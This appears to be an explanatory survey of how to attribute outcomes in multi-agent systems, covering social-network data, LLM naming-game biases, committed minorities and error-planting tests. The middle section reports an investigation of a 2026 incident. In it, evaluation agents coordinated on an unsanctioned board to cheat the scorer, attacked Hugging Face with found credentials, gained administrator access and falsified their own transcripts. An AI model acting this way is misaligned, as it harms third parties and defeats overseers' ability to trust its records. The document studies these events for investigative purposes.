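In the three-agent example, under the earlier Friedkin-Johnsen parameters, A moves from 0.9 to 0.858, B from 0.4 to 0.696 and C from 0.3 to 0.681. The table shows four ways to divide the final mean or its rise.

| Method | A | B | C |
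|---|---|---|---|
| Path integral over final beliefs, from zero | +0.286 | +0.232 | +0.227 |
| Path integral over final beliefs, from the starting beliefs | −0.014 | +0.099 | +0.127 |
| Path integral over starting beliefs, using the influence weights | +0.646 | +0.056 | +0.042 |
| Leave-one-out by removal | +0.395 | −0.069 | −0.084 |

The second row gives A negative credit for a rise that A caused, because A's belief fell slightly while the others' rose. The third row works much better because its formula includes how the agents influence one another. But the investigator must estimate those influence weights, and any mistake in them carries over to the attribution.

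The paper states that its shares describe how the outcome breaks down and are not claims about counterfactual causes. The ranking can also depend on the baseline. In a test on 10,000 social media users, replacing the zero baseline with the population mean left the ranking almost unchanged. Using each user's first-day values reduced the rank correlation to about 0.1, and only about half of the top 100 users stayed in the top 100.

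### The Bluesky study

The paper's main data cover 1,671,587 active users of Bluesky, a public social network, over 14 days in April 2026. The researchers filtered out likely bots, so this is mostly a study of people and a test of the method at scale. They examined five topics: Mythos (a technology topic), US tariffs, the Masters golf tournament, Earth Day and WrestleMania.

Each user has three features, all on a logarithmic scale: followers, posts on the topic, and replies received to those posts. Four outcome measures combine these features. The simplest adds up each user's three features and averages the sums across the population. Two others measure how unequal the sums are, using the variance and the Gini mean difference, which is half the average gap between two users' sums. The fourth, "heat", multiplies the means of the three features together and takes the logarithm of one plus the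 product.

The researchers then compared the full population with a random sample of 100 users from the 5% with the highest combined score for followers and activity on the topic. Such a sample resembles a small simulation built from prominent accounts. The table shows the results for Mythos, with percentage shares for the top 1% of users by followers, the next 9% and the remaining 90%.

| Measure | All users | Sample of 100 prominent users |
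|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1 / 15.2 / 82.7 | 22.5 / 73.3 / 4.2 |
| Heat | 3.7 / 19.9 / 76.4 | 11.3 / 36.7 / 52.0 |
| Variance | 9.7 / 42.3 / 48.1 | 78.3 / 20.9 / 0.9 |
| Gini mean difference | 5.7 / 37.0 / 57.3 | 63.5 / 35.5 / 1.0 |

The upper two tiers accounted for 24% of total heat in the full population but 48% in the sample. The sample overstated the top tier's share on all five topics and all four measures. For heat, though, the differences on individual topics were about as large as the variation between repeated samples, so the evidence of overstatement is mainly that the differences were all in the same direction.

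The top tier has 3.7% of the heat with 1% of the users, while the long tail has 76.4% with 90%. The average top-tier user thus has about four times as much heat as the average user in the tail. The tail's large total share does not show that ordinary users are individually as important as prominent ones.

Much of the tail's share also has little to do with the topic. The heat formula averages a user's shares of total log followers, log posts and log replies, so a third of the total goes to users for having followers, whether or not they posted about the topic. The tail's share of log followers is probably close to its 82.7% share under the mean, because that figure is the same on all five topics and so hardly depends on posts or replies. Followers would then account for about 28 of the tail's 76.4 percentage points.

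Follower count is only one way to define an elite. The 1% of users who posted most had 14.0% of the heat in the full population, and the 1% who received the most replies had 12.1%. The biased sample gave similar figures for these groups, 16.4% and 11.6%. An investigator who ranked agents only by how many others they could reach would miss much of the concentration.

### When a small sample can be corrected

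According to the paper's scaling theorem, if the outcome is an average of separate scores, one per agent, then every sampled agent's share in the sample is its share in the full population multiplied by the same factor. Exaggerated shares can then all be corrected by that one factor. This is not guaranteed for other outcomes, and the paper gives examples where no single factor works.

Take four agents with the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, and suppose an investigator samples only the last two. The full population has a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.5. The sample has a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 2.25. The variance formula and a baseline of zero give these shares:

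| Agent's value | Variance, all four agents | Variance, sample | Mean, all four agents | Mean, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.14 | – | 0.08 | – |
| 2 | −0.14 | – | 0.17 | – |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1.29 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

For the mean, multiplying both agents' full-population shares by 4/3 gives their sample shares. No factor does this for the variance, because the agent at 3 contributes 0 in the full population and −1 in the sample. This agent is exactly at the full population's mean but below the sample's mean, which makes its contribution to the sample variance negative.

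The problem arises because the sample's mean differs from the population's. If the investigator had sampled the agents at 1, 2 and 6, whose mean is also 3, their variance shares would have been exactly right. The paper proves that, for variance, the error left after the best rescaling is proportional to this difference in means. Measured relative to the size of the sample's shares, the error on the Mythos data was 0.89 for the biased samples of 100, 0.046 for random samples of 100, and 0.0016 for random samples of 100,000.

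The paper concludes that outcomes like these require attribution on the full population. Its evidence supports a narrower conclusion, and its limitations section says that the result concerns biased convenience samples, not small samples in general. Random samples can still understate the influence of rare groups. A random sample of 100 contains about one user from the top 1%, and on Mythos such samples assigned that tier an average of 0.8% of the heat instead of 3.7%. An investigator could deliberately include more agents from rare groups and weight the results to compensate. Weighting cannot correct for agents that had no chance of being sampled, such as the 95% of users excluded from the biased sample.

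Even where a single factor works, it corrects only the shares of agents in the sample and gives no estimate for the others. The order of the sampled agents is more reliable. On Mythos, the rankings within the biased samples almost exactly matched those in the full data on all four measures, but the samples included almost none of the ten users with the highest contributions overall.

The researchers also tested the method on simulations of language-model agents. Its rankings correlated with sampled Shapley values at 0.80 for 10 agents and 0.96 for 20. The largest simulation had 1,000 agents and used language models only to set up the personas and messages. Fixed rules then spread the messages. Nobody has yet tested the method on a million agents with an outcome produced by language models.

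### Bias that no single agent shows

Large populations can also develop preferences that their members lack when tested alone. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studies this with the naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each pick a name for the same thing, gaining points if the names match and losing points if they differ. Each agent uses its memory of recent rounds to choose its next name. The game rewards agreement only within pairs, but whole populations of language models still come to agree on a name. They also settle on some names more often than others, even when individual agents have no preference at the start.

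Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the size of the population. Their agents choose between two words and remember five rounds, so there are only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to pick each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations without calling the model again. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words, including pairs related to social bias, such as "man" and "woman".

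With 24 agents, interaction sometimes amplified an individual preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where individual agents had none. For example, Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but in populations of six or more they tended to agree on "gay". In a standard naming game where each agent has a fixed preference, only amplification occurs.

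The difference probably arises because researchers measure an agent's individual preference before it has any memories. An agent that picks evenly between two words at that point may still favour one once its memory contains a mixture of both. A test of single agents would have to include such memories to detect the bias.

As populations grew, the winning word became more predictable. Above a threshold size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen's QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". In populations this large, random differences between agents average out. Flint and colleagues could then predict the outcome with a mean-field model, which tracks the population as a whole rather than individual agents.

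If an outcome is this predictable and all the agents are identical, removing one of them changes nothing. Leave-one-out gives every agent a score of zero and the Shapley value gives each an equal share, but we can't tell from either number why that word won. It is better to attribute the outcome to the model they all run. Populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agreed on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations agreed on "his", although individual agents had nearly the same initial preferences. Replacing the shared model would therefore change the outcome.

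### Agreement by chance

Small populations can agree for no reason beyond luck. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains how with a model called Quantized Simplex Gossip. Each agent has a probability for each of K labels. At each step, a random speaker picks one label according to its probabilities and sends it to a random listener. The listener's probabilities x then move towards that label:

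new x = (1 − α)x + α × (label sent)

The adaptation rate α sets how far they move, and the label counts as a probability of 1 for itself and 0 for every other label.

Suppose every agent starts undecided, with a probability of 1/K for each label. A speaker has to name one label, and the listener treats that arbitrary choice as evidence. If speakers could send their full probabilities instead, no agent would change. Tanaka measures the population's agreement by summing the squares of its average probabilities, which gives 1/K when they are evenly spread and 1 when every agent is certain of the same label. The first message increases this sum by (α²/N²) × (1 − 1/K). The listener is then slightly more likely to pass on the same label, and such small steps can add up to full agreement.

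The model predicts that the number of interactions needed for agreement grows with the square of the population size, N, and that the strength of the early drift towards agreement is proportional to 1/N², and to 1/m if each message contains m sampled labels. Results from experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 closely matched the predictions for population size, and the GPT-4o results also matched the prediction for message length.

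When listeners copy what they hear (α = 1), a label's chance of winning equals its average probability across agents at the start. If 999 undecided agents and one agent certain of label 1 choose between two labels, label 1 wins 50.05% of the time. The certain agent raises label 1's chance by only 0.05 percentage points, so a win for label 1 is almost entirely due to luck.

An agent could still look responsible in a log. If an investigator replayed the run with the same random choices but switched one early message, the other label might win, which would make that message decisive by the counterfactual test. But its sender picked the label at random and might pick the other one next time, so stopping that agent would not make the next run any safer. Chance can have a similar effect late in a run. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes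 populations stuck between two or three names, where one agent accepts an unfamiliar name by chance and drops the names it had. This can break the deadlock and let the majority absorb that agent.

### When a slight shared bias takes over

Tanaka also gives every speaker the same slight bias, h, towards label 1. An undecided speaker then sends label 1 with a probability of e^h/(1 + e^h). With two labels and m labels per message, the chance that label 1 wins is approximately

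1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α

Suppose h is 0.005, α is 0.2 and each message contains one label. An undecided speaker picks label 1 only 50.125% of the time.

| Number of agents | Γ | Chance that label 1 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 40 | 1 | 73% |
| 200 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 800 | 20 | Almost 100% |

A researcher testing single agents would need about 640,000 answers to detect this bias at twice its standard error, but the bias is almost certain to decide the outcome in a population of 800. Tanaka found the same pattern in GPT-4o agents that chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied between runs with 8 agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800.

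An investigator can test for the role of chance by repeating a run with the same agents. If the winning answer varies, chance played a large part. If the same answer keeps winning, the cause may be a shared bias or a particular agent, and the investigator can distinguish these by replacing the suspected agent with an ordinary copy of the model.

### Larger groups that split

Larger groups of agents do not always reach agreement. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) designed a task with a correct answer, partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face, in which a false belief spread among agents. They pick a country's flag and show each agent a small piece of it. Some pieces identify the country, while others fit several. In the main version, random pairs of GPT-4o agents exchange guesses, and each agent remembers up to eight messages.

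Accuracy was highest with 16 agents and declined in larger groups. Wrong consensus, where at least 85% of agents chose the same wrong country, became less common as groups grew, but more groups split between the right country and a plausible rival. Extra agents add evidence that fits the wrong country as well as evidence for the right one. In one example, 4 agents had too little evidence to identify the French flag, 16 agreed on France, and 64 divided between France and Peru.

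Pavlova and Tanaka developed a method for predicting which agent and which view matter most to the outcome, and tested its predictions by intervening on individual agents. The interventions changed the group's answer, but their effect weakened as the population grew. For larger groups, they switched to a mathematical model of the whole population. According to a conference abstract for *Flag Game*, their framework builds on Quantized Simplex Gossip, and its two main factors are how much evidence the agents have between them and how each agent weighs its peers' views against its own evidence.

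Changes that apply to every agent can still have large effects. In a version where all agents see all the guesses, better instructions on how to interpret them raised the average share of correct final answers from 54% to 81%. When agents talked only in pairs, encouraging them to rely more on their peers improved results up to a point and then worsened them. The instructions and the pattern of communication can therefore explain a failure better than any one agent's behaviour.

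### Committed minorities

A minority of agents that never change their minds can overturn a large majority. Ashery and colleagues review earlier work on how large that minority must be. Controlled experiments with people support a threshold of 25%. Some studies of gender conventions in corporate leadership suggest 30–40%, while studies of other conventions report that minorities as small as 0.3% have changed linguistic and social conventions.

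One reason for this range is that the threshold depends on the majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how an agent's choice between two opinions depends on what the rest of the population thinks. An S-shaped curve with two parameters fits the results. The majority force, β, is how strongly agents follow the group, and the bias, h, is their preference when the group is evenly split. In the standard form of this model, an agent chooses opinion A with a probability of

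½ × [1 + tanh(βm + h)]

where m is the share of agents that hold A minus the share that hold the alternative.

Suppose β is 1.5 and h is 0.1, so that agents slightly prefer A. In a large population, the share of agents holding A settles at about 95% if it starts above about 40%, and at about 10% if it starts lower. The starting point can therefore outweigh a shared preference, and the agents that speak first may matter even in a large population. This is consistent with the predictable results of Flint and colleagues, because their agents all start with empty memories.

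In tests with populations of 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly as the population grew, while the bias tended to shrink. The paper concludes that larger groups are at least as likely as smaller ones to get stuck on an opinion their members would not choose alone.

The same curve shows how large a minority permanently committed to A must be to overturn a majority against A. The table gives the smallest share of agents that is enough when β is 1.5.

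| Chance that an uncommitted agent chooses A in an evenly split group | Smallest committed minority that succeeds |
|---|---|
| 55% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 8.9% |
| 45% | 13.4% |

A committed minority of 10% would win in the first two populations and fail in the third, although its members behave the same way in all three. An investigator who saw it win could attribute the change to the minority's persistence or to the majority's willingness to follow, though both would have been necessary.

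In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds used computer simulations to test the idea that public opinion depends on a small number of people who influence unusually many others. Under most of the conditions they tried, large cascades of influence depended mainly on a critical mass of easily influenced people. They allowed that highly influential people can matter, but argued that anyone who claims this has to specify how and test it. If the same is true of AI agents, a cascade that began with one agent might have begun just as easily with another.

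Leave-one-out also misses committed minorities that are larger than they need to be. If 30 agents are committed to a false claim and 25 are enough to convert the rest, each of the 30 gets a contribution of zero, although removing six of them would prevent the error. An investigator who suspects such a group should remove all its members together. The investigator can then restore the group and replace the model behind the other agents to see how much the outcome depended on a receptive majority.

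## The investigation of 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were looking for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation.

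In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct which agents started the board, which directed work on it and how the attack spread. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Checking whether the record was complete

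The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had a copy of the board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Many were millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. The reading used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

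On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

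OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the board. The investigators already had some of them. In a new sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

From the larger set, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a term that recurred in the messages, was part of an agent's name, usually that of a major coordinator. They had assumed it referred to a phase of a project. If they had stopped after the second visit, they might have overlooked the coordinator's role.

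To connect senders with receivers, Sol picked out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read. It rated each message read from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the reader did. The investigators then squared the ratings, so one 5 counted as much as twenty-five 1s. By this measure, a small share of the messages had most of the influence, but squaring makes influence look more concentrated. The ratings are also a model's judgements from a log, and the investigators did not check them with reruns.

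### The agents that stood out

An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 founded the main board late on July 8, after concluding that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a larger budget arrived, and the founder sent it a file of findings. This second agent became the coordinator that the investigators at first mistook for a project phase.

The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, when the attack escalated. Wijk and colleagues call these figures uncertain because they compared counts from two different methods of identifying assignments.

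The coordinator mainly directed projects to deceive the evaluation's scorer, while other agents led the attack. The founder had asked the board for Hugging Face credentials on July 9. Agent 38148c found some the next day, and early on July 11 it became the first to extract data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents joined within hours. That afternoon, agent JAN183411 gained deeper access and became one of the attack's main coordinators.

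The most important agent therefore depends on which outcome is being explained. The coordinator is a strong candidate for the cheating projects, while 38148c and JAN183411 are stronger candidates for the attack.

| Agent | Main role | Evidence that others might have filled it |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Started the main board | Other agents had started a board about five hours earlier |
| Coordinator | Assigned work on the cheating projects | Many agents were already working on them |
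| 38148c | Found credentials and the first way in | Another agent reproduced the second discovery, but only after 38148c had made it |
| JAN183411 | Gained deeper access and coordinated the attack | Hundreds of agents were already attacking Hugging Face |

### What nine out of thirty can show

In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator, either directly or through agents that had passed on part of an assignment. The sample is small, so the share among all the agents could be quite different from 30%. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

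[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the proportion in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. With p = 0.3 and n = 30, this gives 0.323 ± 0.156, or roughly 17% to 48%. Among 1,200 agents, that would be about 200 to 575.

The interval covers only chance variation from sampling, not mistakes in tracing assignments. It also assumes that the investigators sampled from all the agents in their data. The text supports this assumption, but a diagram title in the web version by Wijk and colleagues refers to the 30 sampled agents as "downstream agents". If the investigators sampled only agents that had received assignments, the 30% would not apply to the whole board. One passage also names the founder instead of the coordinator as the source of these assignments.

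Even an exact figure would measure only the coordinator's reach, because an agent can ignore an assignment or receive one for work it would have done anyway. Sol also classified the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons. Sol found interest in the scorer in 97 cases and a direct assignment or division of labour in 25. The other 75 agents could still have followed priorities that a coordinator had set. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and agents' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of why they acted.

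The transcripts establish the order of most events fairly well. They do not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, and the test overrepresented stretches with many known times. The estimates can show that hundreds of agents joined after 38148c's discovery, but may not show which of two agents acted first if the two acted minutes apart.

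Influence on a single decision is sometimes easier to establish. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent wrote that it would not send the email because of the veto. This is better evidence of influence than an assignment count because the first agent asked for a decision and then appeared to follow it.

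### Whether the attack needed any one agent

An investigator would ideally rerun the evaluation without the founder or the coordinator. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and the investigators could not query it.

Removing the founder of the main message board would probably not have stopped agents from communicating, since other boards existed before it. Agents were already using one in late June. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the software system that hosted it, which erased the messages. By July 8, agents in the new evaluation had started another board, and about five hours later the founder created the main one without knowing about it. Without the main board, though, a different board might have attracted fewer agents or led to different projects.

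The evidence about the coordinators is weaker. Around 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped running at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that Sol had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped, and activity fell sharply. This resembles an experiment that removes all the leaders at once, but many ordinary agents stopped too. Wijk and colleagues give another reason for the decline, which is that the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer.

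### Causes that the agents shared

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. When nearly all the agents respond to the same news in the same way, their similarities may explain their behavior better than their differences do.

The agents had their training in common. CyberScoop quotes a statement by OpenAI that it trained the internal model to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration, among other capabilities". According to OpenAI, agents are usually meant to remain isolated, but in some training and evaluation samples they can delegate work to one another. The agents may therefore have accepted assignments because training had taught them to accept work from any sender. An OpenAI researcher suggested this explanation to the investigators, but it was outside the scope of their investigation.

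The tasks also contributed. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Its developers estimate that this is impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they mistakenly concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the answers they had. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check they thought existed, and that effort led to the attack.

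Correcting this belief might have prevented more of the harm than removing any single agent. The belief came from a paper that many agents could read, so stopping the first agent to mention it would probably not have been enough.

These shared causes don't explain why only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board. If OpenAI assigned possible and impossible tasks to otherwise similar agents, comparing the share of each group that used the board would show how much the impossible tasks contributed. The investigators could not make this comparison because their transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the board.

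Human decisions also mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The investigation's terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so its account focuses on what the agents did.

### Falsified records and an unreliable analyst

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents deliberately falsified some of the recorded tool calls. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The agents said they tampered with transcripts to fool the scorer, but investigators who read a transcript that shows one action in place of another may also blame the wrong step or miss the action that mattered.

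The search for falsified calls missed some cases, including one by the founder. The investigators think large-scale concealment is unlikely because they would expect to have seen some attempts that went beyond simple tests but did not fully succeed. The absence of such attempts is reasonable evidence against widespread falsification, but it does not rule out a few important cases.

Agents may also have changed the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, since by then they had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed.

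Names on the board were not secure either, and one agent impersonated another by accident. Agents began signing messages cryptographically on July 13 but had signed only 429 messages by the end of that day. The investigators avoided much of this problem by tracing messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

The investigators' reliance on Sol is harder to correct for. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and the investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that Sol may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, so the coordinator's reach may be overstated. Sol also missed a large amount of data when preparing one figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled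 them.

### The dispute over access

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

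Critics argued that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation can redact the findings and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Some thought the investigators should have withdrawn if they could not examine the agents' earlier coordination.

Wijk and colleagues reply to some of these concerns in the report. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they describe. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

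Withdrawing would have left the public more dependent on OpenAI's own report. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review, says that report contains almost no direct quotations from the models' reasoning. OpenAI also expanded the investigators' access after they pointed out gaps in the data. The critics' objections are strongest on causes, because the investigation's terms excluded much of the evidence about training and earlier coordination.

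### METR's proposals for finding root causes

METR had called for broader access in July, before the investigation began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record serious incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause.

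The table compares the access METR proposed with what the investigators had.

| Proposed access | Access in this investigation | Use for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Sol, but not the main model | Test whether the outcome changes without a particular agent or belief |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps | Trace messages and establish their order |
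| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers | Learn how OpenAI collected the data and ran the evaluation |
| Search the training data | Outside the scope | Find earlier examples of the same behaviour |
| Retrain without parts of the data | Outside the scope | Test whether that training caused the behaviour |

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepts that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. Access to the main model would be the most useful addition for attribution, because investigators could replay parts of the incident without the coordinator or with the false belief corrected. OpenAI says it encrypted the model when deactivating it, so such tests may still be possible.

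## Testing an attribution before acting on it

An attribution usually leads to a change, such as rewriting an agent's prompt, replacing its model or shutting it down. If the attribution is wrong, the change may do harm and the original error will probably recur. An investigator should therefore test the attribution method on cases with known answers, and then test the attribution it produced for the run under investigation.

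### Plant a known error

To test an attribution method, the investigator introduces an error at a known place in a working system and checks whether the method finds it. In the three-agent example, the investigator could give a forged laboratory report to a randomly chosen agent before each of 20 discussions. Random guessing would identify the right agent about seven times. A method needs at least 11 correct answers to beat guessing at the 5% significance level.

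Some test runs should have no influential agent. For instance, all three agents could receive the forged report and reconsider the claim without reading one another's messages. The method fails the test if it still attributes the outcome to one agent's influence, as the DeGroot fit did when A, B and C drifted towards 0.75 on their own.

*AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plants errors automatically. The system starts with successful runs, in which the agents' temperature was set to 0 to limit random variation. A language model then changes what an agent reads or replaces what the agent writes. The planted error fits the task, such as an infinite loop in code or a plausible miscalculation in maths. The system keeps only the runs that now fail, and labels each with the agents and types of error targeted.

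The collection contains 9,533 failed runs from six multi-agent frameworks, more than 50 times as many as Who&When. Many planted errors did not make the system fail. Attempts to plant an error caused failure 76.5% of the time in debates and 34.1% of the time in DyLAN, a framework in which the connections between agents change during the run.

Kong and colleagues also trained models on these runs. The table gives several models' F1 scores for identifying the faulty agents. The score is high only when a model finds most of the faulty agents and flags few others.

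| Model | Aegis test set | Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 35.8 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after supervised training | 76.5 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extra training | 42.0 | 55.6 |

Supervised training raised the score by about 41 points on planted errors but by only 1 point on Who&When. Further training kept improving the Aegis results but worsened those on Who&When. Kong and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to learn the style of the synthetic data.

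### Planted and natural errors

Kong and colleagues give two reasons to think their errors are realistic. First, they took the 14 error types from an earlier study of more than 150 natural failures, and three experts who classified 100 of the runs mostly agreed with the labels. Second, they measured how much whole runs differed in meaning, and the runs in Aegis differed from one collection of natural failures about as much as two natural collections differed from each other.

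A planted message can stand out even when two runs are similar overall, so a method could find it without analyzing the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested this with a classifier that uses only word frequencies. The classifier was right on 65.7% of planted failures, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1. On natural failures, the classifier was right 20.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 54.5%.

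The difference in tasks may explain part of this reversal, because all the coding failures in that test were planted, while most of the failures in tool-using tasks were natural. A second experiment therefore used only tool-using tasks, with 468 failures. The word classifier scored 64.2% on planted failures, against 44.6% for a classifier based on the structure of the run, but it scored lower on natural failures, 58.1% against 63.1%. Planted errors seem to leave traces in the wording, though the effect is smaller than the first experiment suggests.

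*CatchBench* (2026) recommends checking whether planted errors leave signs of editing by training a simple detector to separate altered runs from clean ones. If the detector succeeds by recognising those signs, the errors are too easy to find. An investigator can make the test harder by having the model that planted the errors also reword a few messages in every run without adding an error.

Aegis planted an average of 2.6 errors per run, and its labels count every one as a correct answer, although one may have been enough to cause the failure. An investigator would have to undo the errors one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

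An attribution method that cannot find planted errors is unlikely to be reliable on real ones. Finding planted errors is weaker evidence that the method works, so the investigator should also test it on at least a few natural failures whose cause is known from a rerun.

### Act on the attribution and rerun

If the method attributes a failure to a step, the investigator can test this by correcting that step and letting the system continue. This requires a real rerun, because judge models' predictions of the correction's effect are often wrong.

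Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this test in *DoVer*, partly because they doubted the available labels. They reviewed 29 Who&When logs and considered the labels uncertain in 14. Some of these logs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own error, and in others two agents had contributed to the same mistake.

DoVer splits a failed run into trials, starting a new one whenever the system changes its plan. For each trial, a language model proposes which step was faulty and writes a correction to the orchestrator's plan or to its instructions to another agent. DoVer then restores the system to its state just before that step, applies the correction and continues the run. It does this three times.

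A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the new instruction. The rest are partially validated because the agents made clear progress but succeeded in fewer than two runs.

The first three rows of the table cover research tasks for AI assistants, and the last covers maths problems, for which Ma and colleagues did not classify the hypotheses.

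| Tasks | Edited trials | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a file, but the agent had already opened that file. Instructing the agent to open it again changed nothing. In an inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of a page, which the agent had no tool to do. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDFs, edits led to success on that task and two others that had been inconclusive. An inconclusive result is therefore not evidence against the attribution.

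A successful edit shows that the change was enough to rescue the run, but the cause may still lie elsewhere. The model that writes DoVer's edits sees the correct answer and, although it is instructed not to reveal it, may still steer the agents past an error they made at another step. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same run. To test whether the blamed step matters, an investigator could make equally helpful edits at steps the method did not blame. If those edits rescue the run just as often, the method has not located the error.

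### Repairing what is missing

Some repairs do not depend on finding an agent to blame. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) maps how subtasks depend on one another, checks results as they arrive and keeps those that pass. It then either corrects a faulty action or adds new work. In *Dittany*, a "contribution" is the result a subtask should produce and the conditions that result must meet, not an agent's share of influence.

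For example, a travel planner with a $3,000 budget chooses lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Each booking is valid on its own, but together they exceed the budget by $600. Dittany keeps the transport and searches for cheaper lodging because none of the lodging options already found is suitable.

Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 9,000 tasks across 30 applications. Accuracy was 84.76%, compared with 58.01% without repair and 63.48% for Reflexion, the strongest alternative, which lets the system retry after reading a critique of its first attempt. Accuracy was only 52.54% when repairs could correct individual actions but not add work, so fixing the place where a fault appeared was often not enough.

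Dittany succeeded on 2,838 of the 3,779 tasks that had failed without it, but failed on 431 (about 8%) of the 5,221 that had succeeded without it. An investigator should count such losses before adopting any repair. DoVer's recovery rates cannot measure them, because Ma and colleagues edited only failed runs.

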